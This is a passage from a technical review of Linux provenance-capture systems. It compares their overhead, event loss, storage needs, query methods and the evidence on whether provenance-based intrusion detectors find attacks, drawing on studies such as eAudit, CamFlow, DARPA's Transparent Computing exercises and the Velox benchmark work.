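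eAudit also changed how records leave the kernel. On a 12-processor machine, putting a message into the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the reader took about 2.9. Doing both for every system call would take 3.7 microseconds, which would limit the collector to a few hundred thousand calls a second, while a busy machine can make millions. eAudit therefore gives each processor its own small buffer, which no other processor has to wait for. It moves about 100 records at a time to the shared buffer and wakes the reader once every eight such messages. The time per call falls to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds.

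eAudit lost up to 60% of events in some tests without the small buffers, but none with them, even in a test that made 17 million calls a second. On average, its reader used 3.1% as much processor time as the test programs. The programs took 18% longer to finish, or 5.8% longer excluding three that Sekar and colleagues chose as extreme tests of system calls.

Other researchers have largely confirmed eAudit's low data loss. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran the same seven tests 30 times each on virtual machines with 36 processors. eAudit lost between 0% and 4.9% of its data, while QuickLog2, which adds protection against tampering to Linux Audit, lost between 31% and 98%. Zhao and colleagues were presenting a rival to eAudit, so they had no reason to understate its losses. Mishra and Sekar later accepted in *Sealing the Window* that occasional drops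 may be unavoidable at peak load. In tests that made many system calls and used every processor, they reported a total overhead of 9.5% with a new feature that gives intruders less time to delete records.

### The 2026 comparison

Houssel and colleagues made two sets of measurements. They did not build any of the systems they compared, which makes theirs the most useful test so far. They used three workloads, each meant to represent a common kind of production work:

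- Network: a client makes 50,000 connections to a web server.
- Files: Postmark writes 50,000 files of 512 KB each.
- Processes: a script runs a tiny program 50,000 times.

Their first experiment measured how much processor time bare eBPF capture added on a 24-processor machine. For each workload they recorded one kind of event, either accepting a connection, creating a file or starting a process. They took measurements over ten runs, after ten warm-up runs.

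An eBPF program can attach to the kernel in several ways. A kprobe interrupts the processor when it reaches a chosen function. A tracepoint is a fixed place in the kernel that copies the details of each event for any attached program. A tracing program avoids both the interrupt and the copying because the kernel calls it directly. An LSM program runs when the kernel checks permission.

| Type of eBPF program | Where it attaches | Network | Files | Processes |
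|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM | LSM hook | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Tracing, start only | LSM hook | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| Tracing, start and end | LSM hook | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| Kprobe, start only | LSM hook | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| Kprobe, start and end | LSM hook | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
| Tracing, start only | System call | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| Tracepoint, start only | System call | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
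| Kprobe, start only | System call | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |

The programs in the rows marked "start only" add little overhead, but they record attempts that the kernel may then refuse. A provenance graph should contain only what happened, so most types of program have to run again at the end of the operation to check the outcome. Houssel and colleagues placed the LSM program last among the security modules, as in CamFlow, so it needed to run only once. It had the lowest overhead of the options at the LSM hooks when they included the work of checking the outcome.

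Bare capture therefore adds about 1% overhead for connections and process starts, and about 7% for file creation. These figures are minimums for whole-system capture, because each covers one kind of event and a full record needs dozens.

In the second experiment, they ran complete open-source systems with default settings, each in a Fedora 35 virtual machine, and compared processor time with and without capture. They estimated log loss from events whose true count they knew. For example, if a workload starts 50,000 processes and the record contains 2,000 of those starts, log loss is 1 − 2,000/50,000, or 96%.

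CamFlow had the highest overhead, 55% on the network workload and 45% on the file workload. It still lost 95% to 96% of events in both, but none in the process workload. SPADE added 13.4% overhead in the process workload and lost 91% to 99% of events across the tests. ConProv, a container collector, lost more than 97%. ProvBPF, which uses eBPF and a patched kernel to bring CamFlow's style of capture to containers, also lost a large share of events.

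eAudit lost no events in any workload, at an overhead of 5.9% on network and 12% on files. However, it writes a list of system calls and leaves it to other software to turn that list into a graph. The four systems that built a graph themselves all lost most events in at least two workloads. Part of eAudit's advantage comes from doing less on the monitored machine, although that is also a sensible way to design a collector.

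### Whether a missing event is a lost one

A record can lack an event because the collector was designed or configured to leave it out. SPADE omits individual reads and writes by default, and CamFlow users can filter out whole types of object. Nitro-R, a version of Zhao and colleagues' logger, discards a call if the same process made the same call with the same details within the previous second. Matching events to records is also difficult, because opening one file can create several relations in CamFlow's graph.

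The missing events returned when Sekar and colleagues slowed the test by inserting pauses, which should not have happened if CamFlow had left them out by design. A timing-dependent rule like Nitro-R's could produce the same pattern, but it would not explain why the events returned just as CamFlow's reader stopped using a whole processor. CamFlow's losses on Postmark were therefore almost certainly real.

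Houssel and colleagues reported no such test, so their figures for SPADE and ConProv could combine events lost to overload with events left out by design. ConProv monitors only nine places in the kernel. For SPADE, overload is the likelier cause, because others have also seen Linux Audit, its source of events, lose some. In *Ellipsis* (2022), Linux Audit kept a complete record of a drone's flight-control program at 100 cycles a second but lost events at 200 and above, because its buffer overflowed even at a size of 50,000. Sekar and colleagues saw Linux Audit slow the machine down instead of losing events, so the outcome probably depends on settings.

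The 2026 comparison also tested the collectors under difficult conditions. All three workloads repeat one action as fast as possible, whereas most office computers and many servers are idle much of the time. Sysdig lost most events in other tests but almost none during a kernel compilation. Default buffers may be too small for a heavy load, though CamFlow still fell behind after Sekar and colleagues tried every setting that affected performance. CamFlow's patched kernel also required Fedora 35, which dates from 2021.

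These objections make 95% a poor estimate of what CamFlow would lose on an ordinary day. They matter less for security, because an intruder can wait for a busy period or create one. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that even logging systems designed to withstand an intruder who controls the operating system logged too inefficiently to record the vast majority of attack events.

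### Which tools still have maintainers

Houssel and colleagues also checked which tools still had maintainers. They covered eight provenance systems and five general-purpose collectors, which record events without building a provenance graph.

| Tool | Year | Method of capture | Public code | Maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provenance systems** | | | | |
| SPADE | 2012 | Linux Audit | Yes | Yes |
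| CamFlow | 2017 | LSM hooks, patched kernel | Yes | No |
| Winnower | 2018 | Linux Audit | No | No |
| TRACE | 2021 | Linux Audit | No | No |
| ProvBPF | 2021 | eBPF, patched kernel | Yes | No |
| CLARION | 2021 | Linux Audit | No | No |
| ConProv | 2024 | eBPF | Yes | No |
| eAudit | 2024 | eBPF | Yes | No |
| **General-purpose collectors** | | | | |
| auditd | 2004 | Linux Audit | Yes | Yes |
| LTTng | 2005 | Separate kernel module | Yes | Yes |
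| Sysdig | 2014 | eBPF | Yes | Yes |
| Tracee | 2020 | eBPF | Yes | Yes |
| Tetragon | 2022 | eBPF | Yes | Yes |

The entry for eAudit looks too harsh. Mishra and Sekar merged their new features into eAudit's public code, so work on it continued after 2024. But the same university group was extending its own research, and an organisation would want more assurance than that.

The best collector in these tests therefore has uncertain support, and SPADE, the provenance system with clear support, lost nearly everything under load. The general-purpose collectors all have maintainers, but they use a lot of processor time when set to keep a full record. When Sekar and colleagues had Tracee log all the relevant calls, it used about two to three times as much processor time as the test programs. Tetragon used more than six times as much. They suspected that Tetragon's developers had never intended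 it for continuous logging.

### How much overhead can explain

Until eAudit appeared in 2024, the options for recording every relevant event on a busy Linux server were poor. Linux Audit either made the workload run several times slower or lost events, and CamFlow needed more processor time than the workload itself to keep a nearly complete record. An organisation that tested either tool under heavy load had good reason to reject it. However, nobody has documented such trials, and CamFlow's published overhead of 2% to 22% would not have deterred someone who had only read the paper. On lightly loaded machines, overhead was never a strong reason to reject these tools.

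Overhead is a much weaker explanation for low adoption today. An overhead of 1% for process starts or connections is below the 3% limit that came up in interviews with security managers. eAudit's overheads of 5.9% and 12% are above that limit, but they come from workloads that keep a machine far busier than usual. Organisations with moderate loads could probably tolerate the overhead of complete capture now, but most still do not use it. Part of the reason may be that eAudit is only two years old.

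Overhead still affects the choice of what to record. Sekar and colleagues pointed out that calls such as opening, reading and writing files make up the overwhelming majority of system calls, and these calls connect one file to another in a provenance graph. An organization that records only process starts and network connections avoids most of the overhead and still has a useful security log. Houssel and colleagues also reduced overhead by recording less. When they ran two identical containers and needed the process events of only one, attaching the eBPF program to that container added 0.45% overhead, against 1.66% for recording both and discarding half the events afterwards.

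## Tests of storage, querying and ease of use

Even when a collector loses no events and hardly slows the machine, somebody still has to store, search and understand the record. Researchers have measured these later tasks much less thoroughly than runtime overhead. Pasquier and colleagues did not evaluate any way of storing CamFlow's output, because they regarded it as only a capture mechanism, and they left storage out again when they presented CamQuery a year later. There is even less evidence on ease of use, and some of the most practical evidence comes from a student looking for a tool that a computing centre could run.

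### Why a complete graph only grows

An administrator can usually delete old entries from an ordinary log after a few months, because each remaining line makes sense on its own. But if the administrator deletes everything in a provenance graph from before January, a trace of a report written in March stops at whatever already existed in January. Anyone who wants to trace the full history of anything on the machine therefore has to keep the whole graph.

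Versioning makes the graph even larger. In 2017, CamFlow created a new version of a file or process every time information flowed into it. Suppose a program copies a file by reading and then writing each of 1,000 pieces. Each read creates a new version of the program and each write creates a new version of the copy, which adds about 2,000 nodes. By 2018, Pasquier and colleagues had changed the rule so that an object needed a new version only if information had already flowed out of it. Nothing reads the copy while the program is writing it, so the copy keeps a single node and the job adds only about 1,000. The graph still grows with every operation, even on a machine that repeats the same work every day.

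### How much data a machine produces

CamFlow's developers measured the provenance recorded during a very small job, using wget to fetch Google's home page. The full record took 12.45 kB, and leaving out directories and permission checks reduced it by 20% to 9.98 kB. Neither figure includes the contents of the network packets. A million such downloads would produce about 12.5 GB of full records.

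Much of the data's size comes from the format in which it is stored. CamFlow wrote its records in PROV-JSON, a text format for a provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. A single write to a file produces eleven labelled fields, including the date and the machine's identifier, and takes about 400 characters. Pasquier et al. called the format bloated and reported that colleagues had compressed graphs to 8% of their PROV-JSON size.

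Even so, a busy machine can fill a disk quickly. CamFlow produced just over 25 million edges in a CamQuery test that compiled the Linux kernel. Stored as text at 400 characters each, the edges alone would take about 10 GB, or under 1 GB if the colleagues' compression worked equally well on them.

*Are we there yet?* lists how much storage published security systems needed per monitored computer. These are some of the figures:

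| System | Source of its events | Storage per host per day |
|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | Linux Audit and two other collectors | 179 MB |
| RapSheet | Symantec's EDR product | 358 MB |
| PrioTracker | Linux Audit and Windows event tracing | 999 MB |
| Pagoda | PASS and another collector, Karma | 1.1 GB |
| UNICORN | CamFlow | 25 GB |
| ShadeWatcher | Linux Audit | 59 GB |

The highest figure is about 330 times the lowest, although both systems used Linux Audit. So the choice of collector explains only part of the difference. The rest depends on which events the researchers kept, how they stored them and how busy the machines were.

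The study's datasets give a clearer idea of what complete recording adds. TRACE, from the American defence research agency DARPA, covers a single host subjected to two staged attacks. For another dataset, an unnamed security firm recorded the servers and office computers of ten customers, including schools, factories and healthcare providers. The researchers made a third on five laboratory machines set up to imitate the firm's servers and office computers.

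| | TRACE | Laboratory | Firm's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 1 | 5 | Over 300 |
| Days | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Total data | 62 GB | 23 GB | 16.85 GB |
| Data per host per day | 5.6 GB | 383 MB | 11 MB |
| Events per host per day | 6.5 million | 830,000 | 11,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are calculated by division. For TRACE, 62 GB over 11 days is 5.6 GB a day. For the customers, 16.85 GB over 300 hosts and 5 days is about 0.011 GB per host per day. The TRACE host therefore produced about 500 times as much data per day as the average customer machine.

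The two datasets have events of similar size, 925 and 1,064 bytes on average, so the gap comes from the number of events. The study gives rates of 76 events a second for TRACE and 39 for the customers, but the 39 is the total for more than 300 machines, so each machine produced only about one event every eight seconds. Even an idle computer opens files more often than that, so the firm's EDR product, which collected the customers' data, almost certainly left out or merged most of what happened.

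The 500-fold gap therefore combines the effect of a busier TRACE host with the data saved by an EDR product's selection. The laboratory machines offer a slightly better comparison because they imitated the customers' computers. They produced about 34 times as much data per host as the customers' machines. This suggests that the EDR product's selection reduced the data volume by a factor of tens, though nobody was doing real work on the laboratory machines.

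At TRACE's rate, one host would produce about 2 TB a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A company with 1,000 hosts would need about 2 PB a year, compared with about 4 TB at the rate of the firm's EDR product. Compressing the data to 8% of its original size would reduce TRACE's output to about 450 MB per host per day, still well above the 15 to 100 MB that security managers named as acceptable. Storage is therefore a good reason not to keep a complete graph of every computer in a large company, though it is little obstacle to keeping one for a single important server.

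Researchers have found many ways to shrink the record, but most require deciding in advance which information nobody will need. Bates and colleagues, who called storage a major obstacle to adoption, used a Linux machine's existing security policy to identify the programs on which its security depends. They then recorded a full history only inside or only outside that group. This took up to 74% less storage than Hi-Fi's method, but a trace that crosses the boundary stops there. Pasquier and colleagues added that such a policy is little help to scientists, whose data it may not cover. LogGC, another research system, deletes events that have no value for investigating attacks, though an auditor might have wanted some of them. ProTracer keeps full records only of lasting effects, such as changes to files, and follows short-lived exchanges between programs by passing along a label. An investigator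 can then find where a piece of data came from but not every step it took. Compression preserves the whole record, but software must do extra work to read it.

### Why traces slow down

Finding one file in a large graph can be fast because a database can keep an index of names. A trace is slower because it has to repeat the search for every ancestor it finds. If each node leads back to three earlier ones and none of them overlap, the tenth step back reaches 3¹⁰, or 59,049, nodes. Dependency explosion makes this worse, and the longer a machine has been recording, the further back each trace can go.

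LPM's builders used traces to stop data leaks by checking whether data had confidential ancestors. The search took at least 21 milliseconds on a graph of 6.5 million nodes and 6.8 million edges, all held in memory. According to Pasquier and colleagues, search time grew in proportion to the size of the graph, and LPM's builders warned that a machine in long use would have a far larger one.

As a rough estimate, if each of TRACE's 72 million events added one edge, then after 11 days the graph would be about ten times the size of LPM's, and a search would take about 0.2 seconds. After a year, every attempt to send data would require a search of over 7 seconds, which is too slow for a production server. The search could take even longer, because a graph of that size might no longer fit in memory.

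LPM's builders suggested pruning the graph, a technique that had removed up to 89% of the graph in other work. Pasquier and colleagues calculated that this might reduce the search to 2.3 milliseconds. But pruning only delays the problem, because a graph that grows at 11% of its former rate still reaches the same size after nine times as long.

Investigators can wait longer for a query than a program trying to send an email can, but not indefinitely. The report of queries that took hours or days at an organisation with about 150 workstations comes from the work on PrioTracker, a system for speeding up such queries. Its builders had a reason to emphasise how slow existing methods were, but the volume of data makes the report plausible. At PrioTracker's figure of 999 MB per host per day, 150 workstations would produce about 150 GB a day, or over 4 TB a month, and an intruder may have been present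 for longer than a month.

PrioTracker follows rare events first, so an investigator sees the unusual parts of a trace without waiting for the rest. This works well if the attacker did something unusual, but the actions of an attacker who used the same programs as everyone else would appear late in the results, among the ordinary activity.

### What people can ask

Most database languages work best when users know how many steps separate two items, but users rarely know this when querying a trace. The PASS group therefore designed the Path Query Language. Later groups designed languages for security investigations, including AIQL for searching stored records and SAQL for examining events as they arrive.

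CamQuery has no special language, and its users write short programs in C. Pasquier and colleagues agreed that a language would seem friendlier. They argued that it would have to suit one application, such as access control, and that it would then be hard to express something like the statistics an intrusion detector needs. They showed that a few dozen lines of C were enough for each of five kinds of question about paths:

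| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Does a path exist? | Did anything from a confidential file reach the network? |
| Does every path include a certain step? | Did every download go through the virus scanner before it reached the disk? |
| Do all paths avoid a certain step? | Did the accounts reach the regulator without passing through a text editor? |
| Do two paths stay apart? | Did news of a takeover stay away from the bank's brokerage department? |
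| Does every step of one type have a certain property? | Did only approved programs handle the accounts? |

A compliance officer might ask these questions, but few compliance officers can write C. A query meant to block an action also has to run inside the kernel, where computationally heavy analysis can make the whole machine unstable. An organisation would need a programmer who understood both the kernel and the regulation.

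### Answering questions as events arrive

CamQuery avoids these searches by passing labels along edges as they form. A query consists of three functions. One runs when the query starts, one for every edge that leaves a node, and one for every edge that arrives at a node.

In the leak check, the function for outgoing edges copies the label "confidential" only to edges of a type that carries data. The function for incoming edges raises a warning if the label reaches a network connection. CamFlow always delivers a node's incoming edges before its outgoing edges, so a label cannot arrive too late to be passed on.

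Pasquier and colleagues gave a formula for how long a system call takes under this arrangement:

time = V + n(C + Q) + mC

Here V is the call's normal time, n is the number of edges it adds to the graph and m is the number of nodes. C is the time to capture one edge or node, and Q is the time the query spends on one edge. The formula does not include the size of the existing graph, so a check takes as long after a year as it does on the first day, which was not true of LPM's search.

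In the measurements, the leak check added little time beyond that of capture alone. Postmark took 127 seconds on an ordinary kernel, 145 with capture, and 146 with both capture and the leak check. A kernel compilation took 402, 411 and 417 seconds respectively. On individual system calls, the extra time for the leak check was often too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

A query that does more work for each edge can still be slow. When CamQuery cryptographically signed every part of the graph to make tampering detectable, Postmark took 226 seconds, 78% longer than on an ordinary kernel. Pasquier and colleagues concluded that signing was impractical at this scale. They also ran up to 200 leak checks at once, and overhead rose in proportion to the number of checks. It rose most for Postmark, which spends 85% of its time in the kernel, compared with about 10% for a kernel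 compilation.

The version of CamQuery that runs outside the kernel discards each edge after processing it, and each node once a newer version replaces it or the object it represents no longer exists. While it processed the 25 million edges of the kernel compilation, memory use levelled off at 125 MB for an empty query and 305 MB for one that prepared data for an intrusion detector, so the graph's endless growth is not a problem for queries like these.

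CamQuery's live analysis only works for questions that somebody has asked in advance. Suppose a company learns on Friday that somebody tampered with the prices it downloaded on Monday. Nobody had a reason to label the file on Monday, so there is no label to follow and the company needs the stored graph. Pasquier and colleagues expected users to save the records alongside the live analysis for such cases, which brings back the storage demands and slow traces. CamQuery therefore helps most with monitoring and enforcement, where narrower tools already compete, and least with unforeseen questions, which are the best argument for recording everything.

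CamQuery also worked best on a single machine. It could follow data across several machines and report a leak, but it could not yet block one, because each machine would first need proof that the others were enforcing the same rules. And it assumed that nobody would restore the machine to an earlier saved state. Otherwise, someone who had read one company's secrets could go back to a state in which the labels did not yet show that they had.

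### One event, three graphs

Anyone who writes a query also has to know how the collector represents events. A team that included developers of SPADE, CamFlow and a third system, OPUS, built *ProvMark* to find out how collectors do this. OPUS collects events by wrapping functions in the C library, which most programs use to make requests to the kernel.

For each system call, the team wrote two almost identical programs, one that makes the call and one that does not. In the test for closing a file, for example, both programs open the file but only one closes it. ProvMark runs each program more than once and removes details that change between runs, such as times and identifiers. It then subtracts the smaller graph from the larger, leaving the collector's representation of that call.

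When a program renamed a file, the three systems produced graphs with different structures. The provenance standard did not determine which graph was right, because it supplies a common vocabulary without specifying how to record what an operating system does. A query that recognises a rename by the pattern of nodes and edges in SPADE's graph would therefore probably miss the same rename in CamFlow's. The team reported that people building security software on provenance found it hard to write queries for more than one system.

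The systems also differed in how they handled failed attempts. In one test, a user without the necessary rights tried to replace the system's password file by renaming another file. SPADE recorded nothing because its default rules cover only successful calls. OPUS produced the same graph as for a successful rename, with an error code attached. CamFlow could in principle have recorded the refusal but did not. An investigator who found no record of such an attempt would have to know the collector well to judge whether this was evidence that no attempt had been made.

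Some settings also behaved unexpectedly. SPADE has a filter meant to merge repeated reads or writes into one edge, but the team found that switching it on had no effect, because the filter looked for property names that SPADE did not use. Switching off a different option gave one property a random value. SPADE's developers fixed both faults. They were small, but an administrator relying on the filter to save space would have had no warning that it was not working.

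These reports are good evidence that the systems were hard to use interchangeably, since some came from the systems' own developers. They are weaker evidence about why organisations did not adopt them, because an organisation that used only one collector would rarely notice that another represented file renames differently. The differences would matter more to a company that wanted to sell analysis tools, because it would have to adapt its product to each collector, and each had few users.

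According to the ProvMark team, one day's activity often produces a provenance graph with millions of nodes and edges, while security managers wanted to see between 10 and 100 nodes for each alarm. Pasquier and colleagues noticed that the amount of data could also daunt new users of CamFlow, a whole-system tool. Those users typically began by recording one process or a small group of processes, built a small application on that data, and only then moved to recording the whole machine.

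### A computing centre looks for a tool

Barnstorf (2026), in *Application-agnostic Provenance Auditing for HPC Systems Using libc Interposition*, found that automated provenance recording was almost entirely absent from scientific computing centres, although they ought to be well suited to it. Their users need to reproduce results, and the centre can install software on every machine without any work from individual scientists.

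The search for a suitable tool had begun a year earlier, when *Provenance Auditing in the GWDG* (Barnstorf, 2025) compared thirty tools for the GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. A suitable tool had to work with most scientific software, require no effort from users and hardly slow the computation.

Twenty-one of the thirty systems failed on the first two points. Many worked only inside a particular scientific workflow system, and others required scientists to add commands to their own programs. The second version of PASS failed because it did not run on current Linux kernels. Of the remaining nine, five worked with some common kinds of software, and four (SPADE, CamFlow, ES3 and LPS) worked with almost anything.

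Barnstorf then ruled out SPADE and CamFlow because of their overhead, which the survey put at 12% for SPADE and 12% to 23% for CamFlow. Barnstorf argued that computing hardware and electricity are too expensive to give up a tenth of them. ES3 had no published figure, but its overhead was probably similar. That left three tools that might be worth installing. Dataprov works only with the workflow program Snakemake, and ProvBook only with Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its results. LPS records system calls for any program and had a reported overhead of about 1%, partly because it automatically records less detail when a program handles files very quickly.

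For the later thesis, Barnstorf also required the tool to work with the centre's job scheduler, cover almost all scientific computations and allow the centre to archive the files involved. Only LPS came close to meeting all of these requirements, and its code is not public.

Barnstorf, a student, compared published papers and did not run the tools to measure their overhead. The comparison was probably unfair to CamFlow, because Barnstorf believed that its builders had timed only individual kernel operations. They had also timed whole programs, including a set of Python tests with an overhead of under 1%. Like those tests, many scientific jobs consist mostly of calculation. But correcting the figure might not have changed the decision, since CamFlow still needed a patched kernel on every machine.

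The survey is still useful because it starts from what a particular centre needs, not from what a new system can do, and it shows how quickly those needs narrow the choice. LPS suggests that low overhead and broad coverage are compatible, so the immediate obstacle for this centre was that nobody had published the one suitable program. The survey also notes, as builders seldom do, that people often understand the benefit of provenance only in hindsight, so a tool that requires effort beforehand will find few users.

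### The Göttingen prototype

Barnstorf therefore built a new tool that records only the programs in a scientist's job, not the whole machine. It places its own library in front of the C library, so a program's request to read a file first passes through a function that logs it. Barnstorf preferred this to recording in the kernel because it was simpler to build and would not need repairs whenever the kernel changed.

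The tool takes little effort to use. The scientist puts a short command in front of each step of the job. The tool records which files each process read, wrote, renamed or deleted, and saves copies of the files in a folder the scientist names. Later, the scientist can list past jobs, restore the files as they were before a job or after any step, and rerun the steps that follow. The records fit in an ordinary database with seven tables because the queries are known in advance and concern one job at a time.

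Barnstorf also made a viewer for scientists to inspect real jobs. It shows files and processes in tables, with colours for reading, writing and deleting. It does not draw the usual provenance graph of nodes and arrows, because one step can involve thousands of files, which would make the arrows impossible to follow.

The tests of the recording itself went less well:

| Test program | Result |
|---|---|
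| Small tests in C and Python | Recorded everything |
| Small test in R | Recorded only some file operations |
| Small test in Go | Recorded almost nothing except the start of processes |
| Small test in Julia | Crashed |
| Two machine-learning programs | Worked, with the expected records |
| GROMACS, which simulates molecules | Crashed repeatedly |

Go programs mostly bypass the C library and call the kernel directly. The Julia test crashed because the tool intercepted a function that programs call to exit immediately, so that the tool could save its records first. GROMACS, which runs many operations at once, crashed even with a stripped-down version of the tool that only added a number to a list at each read. A computing centre could not install a tool that might stop a scientist's simulation partway through.

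The tool also reduced the speed of small random reads by 69% and small random writes by 65%, but of large sequential reads and writes by only 11% and 12%. The main cause was an extra system call at every read or write, which the tool made to find the file's name because the kernel identifies an open file by a number. Without that call, small reads were 12% slower and small writes 8% slower. Barnstorf suggested doing the lookup in a separate thread.

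Barnstorf concluded that no implementation that intercepts the C library could be safe enough for such centres. The tests do not support so strong a claim, because they covered only one implementation and Barnstorf did not establish why GROMACS crashed. Fsatrace also intercepts the C library, and it completed all of Grayson and colleagues' tests. But fixing the crashes would still leave the gaps with Go and R. The thesis recommends eBPF, which would mean returning to the kernel and accepting some of the upkeep that Barnstorf had tried to avoid.

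## Tests of whether the graphs find attacks

Organisations put up with burdensome software when it does something they need. Researchers have looked for such a benefit from provenance capture mainly in intrusion detection. In *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018), Han, Pasquier and Seltzer argued that provenance suits the task because it covers the whole system and does not depend on how an attacker gets in. They also warned that detection would mean analysing constantly changing graphs, a problem few people had studied.

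### DARPA's staged attacks

DARPA made the biggest investment in the idea. Defense News' *DARPA sees future of cybersecurity in transparent computing* (2014) reported that the agency was offering $60 million for a programme called Transparent Computing. The programme targeted advanced persistent threats, intruders who work slowly over a long period so that each action blends in with ordinary activity. According to DARPA's programme page, *Transparent Computing*, such intruders could go unnoticed for years because modern computers are opaque. The programme would make the interactions between a system's components visible. ExecutiveGov reported that it would run for two years, with two optional one-year extensions.

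The programme tested its systems in staged attacks. Some teams built collectors, others searched the collectors' records for attacks, and an independent team played the attacker. Irshad and colleagues, who built the TRACE collector, valued this arrangement because it gave them only one attempt per exercise, whereas researchers who test their own prototype can keep refining it until the results look good.

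TRACE used SPADE to record provenance on each host, then joined the hosts' graphs at their network connections. To limit dependency explosion, it also split the Firefox browser into units, as Lee and colleagues had done with other programs. In a typical attack, Firefox visited a malicious website that took control of the browser. The browser downloaded and ran a program, which connected to the attacker and sent back information about the machine. Irshad and colleagues counted each of these actions as a step.

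| Exercise | Attacks | Teams searching TRACE's records | Attack steps | Steps found by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 41 | 26 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 1 |

In the first four exercises, TRACE's records contained evidence of 77 of the 100 steps. Irshad and colleagues report more than 80% overall, but even a perfect fifth exercise would not quite have raised the total that high. Some steps were missing because TRACE did not record the system call involved. In the fourth exercise, for example, the attackers inserted code into the program that handles remote logins by using a debugging call that the builders only added to TRACE's list afterwards. That list grew from 47 system calls to 66 over the programme, so a collector meant for unforeseen attacks still depended on someone predicting which calls would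 matter. The attackers also shut SPADE down during one attack, and the rest of that attack went unrecorded.

The teams found 68 of the 77 recorded steps, counting a step as found if any team found it. This suggests that the records were good enough for a skilled analyst to find most of an attack, but the teams' results varied widely. In one attack that used a stolen password, one team found every recorded step and another found none. In the last exercise, the only team searching TRACE's records noticed a single step, the copying of a file onto the machine.

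TRACE collected 111 GB of data, or about 1.5 billion events, in four days during the first exercise. Splitting Firefox into units initially slowed browser benchmarks by an average of 452% and produced 3,984% extra data. By the end, the slowdown was 18% and the extra data was 10%. These percentages cover only the changes to Firefox.

There is no obvious public record of an agency or company putting one of the programme's systems into daily use, although an agency might keep such use secret. Most later research on detection does rely on the programme's datasets. *Accelerating Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Research with PIDSMaker* (Bilot, 2026) lists 13 datasets from Transparent Computing and a related DARPA exercise. Together they take up about 1.5 TB but contain only 24 attacks.

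### Eight detectors in one framework

A common way to teach a detector what normal activity looks like is to hide part of the graph and train a model to predict it. Given the report program and prices.csv from the worked example, a trained model should predict that the program reads the file. If the program deletes the file instead, the size of the prediction error becomes the anomaly score. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

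Papers on such detectors have often reported near-perfect results. To check them, Bilot and colleagues rebuilt eight detectors in a single framework so they could test each on the same data, using the same definition of success. The experiments took 453 days of computing time, according to the *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

Detectors' measured success depended heavily on what each study counted as malicious. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025), two of the researchers explained that some earlier papers had labelled everything within two steps of an attack as malicious, while others had labelled everything descended from it. A detector could then get credit for flagging a harmless system library that the attacker's program had loaded. When the researchers went through the DARPA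 data by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

They identified nine shortcomings in the detectors and in how people had tested them:

| Shortcoming | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Alarms cover whole graphs or neighbourhoods | An analyst may have thousands of items to check |
| Standard measures count nodes, not attacks | A detector can score well and still miss an entire attack |
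| Researchers set alarm thresholds by hand | The threshold does not adapt to a different machine |
| Researchers tune their own detector but not its rivals | New detectors look better than they are |
| Papers do not measure instability | A good result may be down to luck |
| Some detectors learn from the test data | They use information they would not have in practice |
| Designs are complex, and researchers rarely compare them with simple ones | Nobody knows whether the complexity helps |
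| Detectors need too much time or memory | They do not scale to many machines |
| Detectors work poorly in real time | Alarms may come too late |

Bilot and Pasquier thought better experiments or small changes could fix the first six. They considered the last three more serious because those come from the basic design. Instability is also a practical problem. Retraining the same detector on the same data could give a significantly different result, so an organisation that ran a successful trial could not be sure the detector would perform as well after its next round of training. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) recommended at least 100 GB of memory to run its framework on the smallest datasets and 500 GB on the largest.

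Bilot and colleagues then built a much simpler detector, Velox. It processes one edge at a time and uses only text, such as file paths, command lines and network addresses. A small neural network uses the text for the two nodes to predict which system call connects them. The researchers measured success by whether a detector flags at least one node from every attack without raising many false alarms. By this measure, Velox matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets. It also needed far less time and memory.

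The main advantage of a provenance graph over a list of events is that a detector can follow chains of causes, and Velox never does. If Velox detects attacks as well as models that use the graph's structure, an ordinary log with the same names and events might be enough for detection, which would weaken the case for provenance graphs.

However, the DARPA data may be too easy. Velox's success surprised Bilot and Pasquier, who pointed to other researchers' finding that the datasets contain artificial background activity and unusually conspicuous attacks. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* with a method even simpler than Velox. They listed every program name and path seen during training and flagged any process not on the list.

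They compared the list with Velox, two other published detectors and a new one of their own, Theseus, on four DARPA datasets. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a detector finds most of the malicious processes and raises few false alarms. With thresholds fixed in advance, the list had the best F1 score on all four datasets, but its results were still not good. On its best dataset, Theia, it found about 60% of the malicious processes, and 82% of its alarms were false.

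Theia also produced the best evidence that a more elaborate model can help. Theia's records had values for 87% of descriptive fields such as paths and command lines, compared with 24% to 53% for the other three datasets. Theseus, which takes account of a process's neighbours in the graph, clearly beat the other trained models on Theia. With a lower threshold it also beat the list, scoring 0.62 against 0.27, though Guerra and colleagues found that threshold by trying several on the test data. Theseus had no consistent advantage on the other three datasets. The graph may therefore be more useful for detection than the DARPA results suggest, but the evidence comes from only one dataset.

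### Detectors on a company's computers

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five published detectors (Magic, Flash, Orthrus, Kairos and NodLink) on data from a large technology company instead of DARPA's. They kept the detectors' original settings. The company's two security services covered about 5,000 Windows machines and 10,000 Linux servers.

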